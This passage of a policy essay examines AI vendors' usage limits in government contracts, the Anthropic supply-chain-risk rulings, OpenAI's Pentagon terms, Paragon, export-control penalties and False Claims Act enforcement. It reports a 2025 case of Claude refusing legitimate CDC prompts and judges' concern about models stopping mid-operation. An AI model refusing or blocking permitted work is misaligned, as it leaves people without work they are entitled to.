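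Few contractors will want to risk a dispute with their largest customer over such distinctions. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Companies that might ignore a clause in a model licence may do more than the government has asked, because the government can take away their business.

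### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, completed after Trump and Hegseth had announced the bans. Michael wrote that Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because it was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

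Lin also thought the government had not acted as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential days before he declared it a threat. The department kept negotiating afterwards, and agencies later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive work. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

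The designation also failed on other grounds. It violated the Fifth Amendment because Anthropic had no chance to respond before it took effect. Lin held that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in section 3252, and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from dealing with it. The statute also requires the department to find that no milder measures were reasonably available, but the record contained nothing about which ones it had considered.

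Lin protected Anthropic from punishment but left the department "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Anthropic had not won the right to keep its customer or to keep the two prohibitions in force. Amodei had never asked for a right to keep the customer, and had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered the same events under the 2018 Act. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion. The majority relied heavily on the ordinary meaning of two verbs. It took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic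 in court. On this reading, the majority said, the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a supplier can be a risk without any bad intention.

According to the majority, Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. These had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down in the middle of military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

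This is a reasonable answer to a claim that Anthropic has no influence. The department can keep an old model running indefinitely, but it will want better ones, and it depends on Anthropic to build them. Still, the department tests each new model before using it, so a supplier that wanted to sabotage an operation would have to build in a flaw months in advance and hide it from those tests.

The evidence of past refusals is weaker. In the California case, the government repeatedly cited an incident in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The incident shows that built-in restrictions can block legitimate government work, but not that Anthropic would block it on purpose.

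The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, and Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes its reasoning at length. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had rewarded it with a contract. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and acted only after he refused the term. This timeline is good evidence that the refusal caused the break. It explains less well why Hegseth also tried to stop private companies from buying Claude for their own purposes, since that would not have resolved a disagreement over a military contract.

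The 2018 Act also requires the department to consider less intrusive measures. The majority accepted that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into how each contractor used Claude. It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252.

### The dissent and the appeals

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the 2018 Act differently. The definition lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, so she took the word to mean intentionally subversive acts that rely on deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. In her view, Congress did not mean the Act to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

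Both readings have some support in the text. "Maliciously" qualifies only one of the listed acts, which suggests that Congress did not require malice for the rest, and "any person" is broader than "an adversary". But the majority's definition would cover many ordinary suppliers. For example, a mapping software company that can suspend an account for non-payment can also "deny" the use of its product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe different threats.

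The majority needed Claude's built-in restrictions to find a risk of "manipulation", because a contract clause cannot make software stop working. Under the ruling, a supplier that can enforce its usage policy technically therefore fits the definition better than one that relies on its customer's word, so more effective limits would make it easier for the department to exclude a supplier.

In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, and the designation remains in force. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic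 PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government appealed an injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April.

Neither court had to decide whether the department had broken the usage policy, or what Anthropic could have claimed if it had. In these cases, nobody has accused the department of using Claude for either forbidden purpose.

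### Palantir in the middle

Because Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, it depended on its partners for information about how the military used Claude. One attempt to learn more led Michael to complain in his memo that, during active military operations, Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use that their contract with the prime contractor clearly permitted. He later explained that an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor that supports the department's operations. Bot Mutiny notes that, according to media reports in the court record, Anthropic had expressed concern to Palantir about how Claude was used on January 3, when US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

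The executive's question may have been about ethics, the law or whether Claude could do the job, and Anthropic has suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Before the department acted against the company, Amodei told it that he had no objection. Michael still wrote that the episode had raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, and the D.C. Circuit counted the dispute in the department's favor.

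If a supplier can't see how its product is used, asking its partner is about the only check it has. That check is weak because Palantir earns much of its revenue from the government and has more reason to please the department than to investigate it. A supplier could negotiate a right to regular reports on the general kinds of use, so that its questions would seem routine rather than accusatory. Even then, the details of a military operation would presumably stay secret.

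### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to the excerpts it published, the department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a term against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance based on personal data bought from commercial brokers.

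The weapons term is narrower than Anthropic's because it forbids only what other rules already restrict. Department policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not require a person to approve every shot. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the department could not loosen the limit by rewriting its policy. The added surveillance term is closer to what Anthropic wanted, though the word "intentionally" leaves room for dispute about data an agency collects by accident.

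OpenAI also relies on technical limits that Anthropic did not have with Claude Gov. It provides the models only through the cloud, which keeps them off drones and other equipment in the field. It runs its own safety software, including classifiers, and has staff with security clearances involved in the work. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". OpenAI had just signed a deal with the customer Anthropic was losing, so his judgment deserves somewhat less weight.

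The technical limits do let OpenAI observe some uses and intervene. They probably work better for weapons than for surveillance. A model that runs only in a data centre is poorly suited to a drone that has lost its connection, whatever the contract permits. But a classifier could not easily distinguish a lawful analysis of foreign phone records from a forbidden analysis of American ones, because the two requests may differ only in whose records they are.

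The agreement also does not settle what happens if OpenAI's software refuses a request that the department's lawyers consider lawful. OpenAI can defend the refusal as a safety measure, while the department can call it a breach of the "all lawful purposes" term. The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 Act would give the department a second argument. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, so they evidently saw the danger for their own companies, or at least for their industry.

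### A standard clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy through, proposed a similar term in March 2026. Its draft clause would have given the government a licence to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose, and would have barred those systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The clause would have taken precedence over a supplier's ordinary commercial terms.

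The draft would have made the government's contractor responsible for the model developer's compliance. Suppose a small reseller sells an agency a chatbot built on another company's model. Under an ordinary flow-down obligation, the reseller passes the developer's usage policy on to the agency. Under the GSA's draft, the reseller would have had to get the developer to agree that the policy does not apply, or stop selling to the agency. A reseller has little power over a large AI developer, so developers would probably make special versions for the government, as Anthropic did, or leave part of the market to companies with fewer objections.

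The ban on refusals would also have gone further than an "any lawful use" term. That term stops a supplier from objecting to a use, whereas the GSA's draft would have required the supplier to build a product that does not refuse it either. A developer would probably struggle to comply fully, because models refuse some requests as a result of their general training, and developers cannot always tell which policy, if any, caused a particular refusal.

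### Paragon and Italy

The Israeli-founded spyware maker Paragon enforced a usage limit against a government, though a less powerful one. It sells governments a phone-hacking program called Graphite, and its terms forbid them to target journalists and activists. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users that someone had targeted them with Paragon's spyware. They included the editor of an Italian news site and a founder of a group that rescues migrants at sea. Within days, the Guardian reported that Paragon had cut Italy off.

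Accounts differ on who ended the contract. Paragon later said that it had stopped supplying Italy because the government declined its offer to help find out whether anyone had used Graphite against the editor. A committee of the Italian parliament said that the intelligence services had suspended the contract and then ended it after the public outcry. The committee found no evidence that the services had targeted the editor. It found that they had used Graphite on activists, but with legal authorisation.

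If the committee's last finding was legally correct, a supplier that had accepted an "any lawful use" term would have had no contractual ground to object to the surveillance of the activists. Paragon's own terms, by contrast, gave it a reason to withdraw whether or not an Italian official had properly authorized the surveillance.

Paragon learned of the problem from outsiders, as Microsoft did with the Israeli military's recordings. But Paragon had more leverage over its customer than Anthropic. Spyware depends on flaws that phone makers keep repairing, so a government that loses its supplier soon has a tool that doesn't work on new phones, whereas Claude Gov would keep running. Paragon could also afford to lose Italy, which couldn't scare away its other customers. The US government put Anthropic's sales to thousands of defense contractors in doubt, and Anthropic says the designation has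 cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

### Who should set the limits?

The department's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can question a secretary of war, but neither can do much about the chief executive of a software company. If every supplier set its own list of forbidden missions, a commander would have to check all of them before planning an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a supplier of critical technology that "reserves control over lawful military uses". His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, backed the government, but people who dislike this administration could make the same objection about a company whose politics they distrust.

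The argument is stronger against the surveillance prohibition than against the one on weapons. A company that says its product cannot reliably choose targets is describing the product, as a helicopter maker does when it states a maximum load, and it probably knows more about the product's failures than the buyer does. Anthropic has no special authority on how much surveillance of Americans the law should allow, which is a political question. But the company also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that is a point about the product.

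Anthropic's best argument is that refusing to sell for a particular purpose does not give it command of the military, because the government can still buy elsewhere or build its own tool. Justice Department lawyers made the corresponding argument for the customer when they said that Anthropic "has no right to contract with the Department", according to MLex's *Anthropic won't be irreparably harmed by risk designation, US government says* (2026). If both sides are free to refuse a deal, neither has imposed a policy on the other. The department's case becomes much weaker once it uses its power over other companies to punish a supplier for refusing.

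NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either forbidden purpose. If so, the prohibitions would have ruled out few missions unless the department later changed its mind, and its real objection was to letting a supplier set the limits.

Even then, one supplier's refusal would have delayed the department more than constrained it. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Suppose five companies could supply a good enough model, and each had an independent 80% chance of insisting on a given prohibition. The chance that all five insist is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the department would find a willing supplier about two times in three. The companies' decisions are not really independent, because each has seen what happened to Anthropic.

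Congress could avoid this problem by making the prohibitions law. An "any lawful use" term would then exclude those uses for every supplier and subcontractor, and the limits would come from legislators whom voters can remove.

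## What a breach costs

Even if Congress wrote a usage limit into law, a user who wanted to break it would still weigh the profit against the likely punishment. Let *G* be the gain from a breach, *q* the chance that somebody catches and punishes the offender, and *S* the cost of the punishment. The breach pays when

*G* > *q* × *S*.

The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in these terms in 1968. *S* includes everything the offender could lose, such as forfeited profits, future contracts or years in prison. *G* is only what the breach earns beyond the best lawful alternative. A manufacturer that could sell every AI server it builds to honest buyers at the same price would gain nothing by selling to a smuggler, but a broker with no lawful customers would gain the entire commission.

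### A broker's calculation

Suppose a broker earns 10% for diverting $510 million of servers, the amount that prosecutors say reached China within a few weeks in the Super Micro case. *G* is then $51 million. The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* lets the Commerce Department impose a civil fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The $300,000 had been adjusted for inflation to $374,474 by January 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. For a deal this large, the maximum fine is twice the value of the servers, or $1.02 billion. A 5% chance of paying it costs the broker $51 million on average, which cancels the profit.

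This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the deal. If the servers are worth *V* and the broker's margin is *m*, the gain is *mV* and the maximum fine is 2*V*, so the breach is profitable on average whenever *q*, the chance of the maximum fine, is below *m*/2. For a broker with a 40% margin, that chance would have to reach 20% to cancel the expected profit. Smuggled chips tend to cost more when honest sellers can't supply them, so tighter controls may raise the margin and make the same amount of enforcement less effective.

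A fine is a weaker deterrent when the offender is a shell company, because it cannot take more than the company has. *S* is therefore the smaller of the fine and the offender's assets. If the broker sends the profits abroad and leaves $100,000 in the shell, *q* × *S* is at most $100,000, even if the government is certain to catch the company. That is far less than a gain of $51 million. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prosecutors described Hao Global, the company that pleaded guilty in Houston, as having virtually no operational assets.

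Export law partly makes up for this by holding other people liable. Anyone who finances, transports, stores or services goods while knowing of a violation commits one too, and a freight company or a lender may have plenty of assets. A convicted offender also forfeits the goods and the gross proceeds, not just the profit.

Individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years for a willful violation. Each of the three Super Micro defendants originally faced maximum terms totaling 30 years, according to the Department of Justice.

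A prison term is hard to put into the formula. For a 5% chance of prison to offset a $51 million gain, the broker would have to dread prison as much as losing $1.02 billion. Some people would, though most people probably never make this calculation. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence. If that holds for smugglers, more inspections would deter them more than longer maximum terms.

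### What exporters have paid

Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed in February 2026 to pay the highest fine the law allowed. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), Applied Materials had sent about $126 million worth of machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a blacklisted Chinese company without a licence. The fine was twice the value of the machines. Applied Materials must also audit its export compliance several times, and the employees responsible no longer work there.

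LexBlog notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) settles most cases for less than the maximum, often much less. If a typical fine were half the deal's value instead of twice its value, the broker with a 10% margin would still expect to profit as long as *q* was below 20%.

Cadence, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, agreed to plead guilty in July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes at least 59 exports to a Chinese military university that had been on the US blacklist since February 2015 and bought under an alias. Cadence's export control officer warned staff the day the university was listed, but sales continued for more than five years. The head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters. The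 criminal penalties came to nearly $118 million and the civil ones to over $95 million, but each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, which brought the total to just over $140 million.

Employees involved in these sales earned commissions, so a salesperson collected part of *G* within months, while the company paid *S* years later. A large corporate fine may do little to deter that salesperson unless the company takes back the commission or makes it conditional on a clean audit.

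Private lawsuits can increase the cost. Seagate, a data storage company, paid a $300 million fine over sales to a blacklisted Chinese company. It has since agreed to pay another $175 million to shareholders who said it had misrepresented whether it was allowed to make those sales, according to Law360's *Seagate Inks $175M Deal With Investors Over Illegal Sales*.

BIS can also bar a company from any transaction in goods covered by US export rules, and other companies may not deal with it in such transactions. After certain criminal convictions, the ban can last ten years. An emergency order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. A ban works on foreign buyers that American courts cannot reach, if they need American goods. A data centre operator that buys new chips every year might fear it more than a fine. A smuggler can start another company, although BIS can extend a post-conviction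 ban to related companies if it finds the connection.

| Sanction | Real figures | Who can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of an account | Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 | Users who open new accounts or download a model |
| Contract damages | No developer had sought any for a breach of its usage terms as of 2025 | Users who never accepted the terms |
| False Claims Act settlement | $294,000 to nearly $15 million in cybersecurity cases, 2021–2025 | Companies whose work involves no federal money |
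| Export penalty | $300 million (Seagate), $252 million (Applied Materials), over $140 million (Cadence) | Shell companies with no assets |
| Prison | Up to 20 years for an export offence | People whom US authorities cannot arrest |
| Ban on US goods | Up to ten years after a conviction | Smugglers who start again under another name |

### Paying insiders to report

The False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, helps expose breaches that the government cannot see. A Navy officer can measure a missile fin but cannot see how the machine shop that made it manages its passwords. The shop's employees can, and the Act gives them a reason to report what they know.

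The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to make one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, as Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) explains, so an executive who signs a security affirmation without checking it risks liability. The government can recover three times its loss plus penalties.

An insider can sue on the government's behalf in a qui tam suit. The case stays sealed while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. If the department takes over, the insider generally receives 15–25% of the proceeds. An insider who continues alone and wins receives 25–30%, according to the Privacy + Security Academy's *Protecting Privacy and Combating Cyber Fraud* (2023).

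Swiss Automation, an Illinois machine shop, supplied parts to defense contractors but had no contract with the Defense Department itself. The government alleged that the shop still caused false claims by failing to protect the drawings of certain parts when it knew that the cybersecurity clause applied to suppliers. The shop agreed to pay $421,234, according to the Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*. Jaime Gomez, a former quality-control manager, received $65,291 of that.

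The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with the shop, which contains no admission of liability, classes $146,231 of the payment as restitution. The shop paid almost three times that amount in total. The process can also be slow, as Gomez sued in August 2022 and the parties settled in late 2025. One of the nine purchase orders in the case dates from October 2023, 14 months after he sued. The shop may not have known about the sealed suit by then, so an investigation that protects the insider can also let an alleged breach continue.

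Whistleblowers started seven of the following ten cybersecurity cases.

| Company | Settled | Amount | How the case began | Insiders' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Net Federal Services | February 2025 | $11.2 million | Government | — |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Whistleblower | — |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Whistleblower | Over $1.5 million |
| Illumina | July 2025 | $9.8 million | Whistleblower | — |
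| Aero Turbine and Gallant | July 2025 | $1.75 million | The companies' own disclosure | — |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | Whistleblowers | $201,250 |
| Swiss Automation | December 2025 | $421,234 | Whistleblower | $65,291 |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | Government assessment | — |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2.04 million | Whistleblower | About $375,800 |
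| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | Whistleblower | — |

The shares for Raytheon and Georgia Tech come from JD Supra's *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples*, and the share for Honeywell comes from Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*. The table leaves out Hill Associates, which settled a mix of claims for almost $15 million, more than the $13 million that Smoak (2026) calls a record in *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M*. Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, reports that ILC's parent company said it had fixed the problems before settling, without admitting liability.

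The pattern predates these ten cases. Hogan Lovells (2026) counted 16 cybersecurity settlements between October 2021 and the end of 2025, and reported that most came from whistleblowers' suits. The Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits across all kinds of fraud that year, while the government opened 401 investigations.

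LOGZONE is an exception because the case came from a government assessment rather than an insider. The company had given itself a perfect security score of 110. Government assessors later scored it at −170, as the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* reports. Somebody inside the company must have been able to see a difference of 280 points. Rewards for reporting don't help if nobody understands the requirement, or if everyone who does is unwilling to risk their job.

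### Is the expected penalty large enough?

These settlements probably don't deter a contractor that cares only about money. The Defense Department estimated that meeting the security standard would cost a small business $148,200 in the first year. If the settlement would be the same size as Swiss Automation's, a company would save money by ignoring the standard unless *q*, the chance of having to pay, was above 35%.

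The true figure looks far lower. Adding the three settlements from 2026 to Hogan Lovells' count gives 19 in about five years, and some of those companies weren't defense contractors. Roughly 80,000 companies were expected to need outside certification under CMMC. If a quarter of them had broken the rules, 19 settlements would mean about one offender in 1,000 paid. With a settlement of $421,234, the expected cost per offender would then be around $400.

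This is too pessimistic in some ways. More cases may be under seal. A company under investigation also pays lawyers and may lose customers. The government can still bar Swiss Automation from federal work, because the settlement reserves that right. A contractor that earns most of its income from defense work would lose much more from such a ban than from the settlement. But even if these other costs were 20 times the settlement, the expected cost would be only about $8,400.

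Hogan Lovells also points out that settlements are usually tiny compared with the contracts. Georgia Tech Research Corporation settled for $875,000, although the government alleged that it had entered into more than $1.6 billion in government contracts. The settlement was less lenient than this comparison implies, since the government presumably received most of the research it paid for. Still, the comparison suggests that triple damages are a weaker threat than they sound when neither side can say how much an unprotected network reduced the value of the work.

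Model licences lack even this much backing. If an employee of Company C discovers that the company is using Developer A's model to search colleagues' messages, the False Claims Act offers no reward for reporting it unless federal money is involved. Developer A could offer its own reward and, if it hosted the model, close Company C's account when a report proved true.

Rewards have more potential in export control, where the fines are larger. In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed paying people who report chip smuggling a share of the fines. At the False Claims Act's minimum of 15%, an insider who exposed a breach that drew a fine as large as Applied Materials' would receive about $38 million. That might tempt a broker or a warehouse manager to report the others involved, which would make smuggling schemes harder to keep secret.

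### Who ends up paying

A deceived supplier may pay some of the cost of a breach and still make a profit. Super Micro has had to pay for investigations and lawyers, but at a 10% margin it would have earned $250 million on its $2.5 billion of sales to Company-1. Whether those sales left the company better off depends on its legal costs and on whether it could have sold the same servers to someone else.

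Suppliers can also profit by not asking questions. A supplier that lawfully sells to a customer who later diverts the goods is generally liable only if it knew what was happening. In the broker example, a 5% chance of the maximum fine was just enough to remove a 10% margin. If prosecutors can prove a supplier's knowledge in only half of such cases, its chance of paying the fine falls to 2.5%, and the sale becomes profitable again. The ban on "self-blinding" should prevent this, but investigators have to prove that the supplier avoided the facts on purpose. Faisal reports that the server maker Gigabyte traced servers found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia and said it did not know how they got there. That may well be true, but denying knowledge is also the safest answer for any supplier in that position.

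Contracts often move the cost further down the chain through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. Meta's Llama licences require users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of the model. Suppose a victim wins $10 million from Developer A, Company B has agreed to indemnify A, and Company C has agreed to indemnify B. If C has only $200,000, B pays the remaining $9.8 million. If B is a small company too, A bears most of the loss.

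An indemnity from a company with no money protects nobody, but a developer that holds one may still feel covered and stop asking what that company's customers do. Courts also often refuse to enforce an indemnity for deliberate wrongdoing, so it may fail in the worst cases.

A deposit would work better against a shell company, because the supplier would already hold the money. If an inspection has a 50% chance of exposing diversion, the deposit would have to be 20% of the deal to offset a broker's 10% margin. On $510 million of servers that is $102 million, which a real data centre company might be able to borrow but a shell probably could not. Honest buyers would bear the cost of tying up the money until the inspection. If replicas could fool the inspectors nine times out of ten, the deposit would have to be as large as the deal.

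A company is sometimes liable for a breach it had no part in. Mayer Brown notes that Nightwing bought Raytheon's cybersecurity business and became responsible for its alleged failures. A buyer who expects this will examine a company's security before buying it, and may find problems the government never looked for.

### Moving liability upstream

Several proposals would make the developer or supplier responsible for more of what happens downstream. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that AI developers should be strictly liable for certain harms, even if they had taken reasonable care, and should be required to carry insurance. Insurance would address the shell company problem, since the insurer could pay when the developer could not. The insurer would also have its own reason to ask who was using the model.

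California legislators passed a more limited bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, including harm from versions that others had modified. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In the European Union, a 2024 directive on defective products covers software and prevents manufacturers from using a contract to escape liability to injured people. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Its main limitation here is that it covers only defective products, and a model used to commit fraud may not be defective.

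Legislators could drop the requirement to prove that a chip supplier knew of a diversion, and fine the supplier whenever a customer diverts its chips. Suppliers would no longer gain by not asking about their customers, but they would also refuse many honest ones. Suppose a supplier earns 10% on each sale and is always fined twice the sale's value if the customer turns out to be a smuggler. If 15 customers each ordered $10 million of chips and one was a smuggler, the supplier would earn $15 million and pay a $20 million fine. If it couldn't tell which customer was the smuggler, it would do better to refuse all 15.

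Some of those customers would then go to suppliers outside the rules. This objection is stronger for models than for chips. A company that cannot get an American model on acceptable terms can download a Chinese one the same day, and the best Chinese models are only months behind. If strict liability led American developers to stop releasing open weights, users would switch to Chinese models and American usage policies would apply to even fewer people. Nvidia's chips are harder to replace, because Huawei's processors are less capable and its customers have to adapt their software. A data centre would probably tolerate a lot of questioning before switching.

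A supplier that could reduce its liability by making specified checks would have less reason to turn away honest customers. The checks might include identifying the buyer's owners, confirming the electricity supply and accepting random inspections, and the supplier would pay the full penalty only if it had skipped them. The Justice Department already does something similar after a violation. Shumaker reports that Aero Turbine and its private equity owner, which disclosed their own violations and cooperated, paid about 1.5 times the government's loss instead of the usual two times. The checks would have to be hard for a smuggler to defeat, or suppliers could reduce their liability just by collecting more signed statements.
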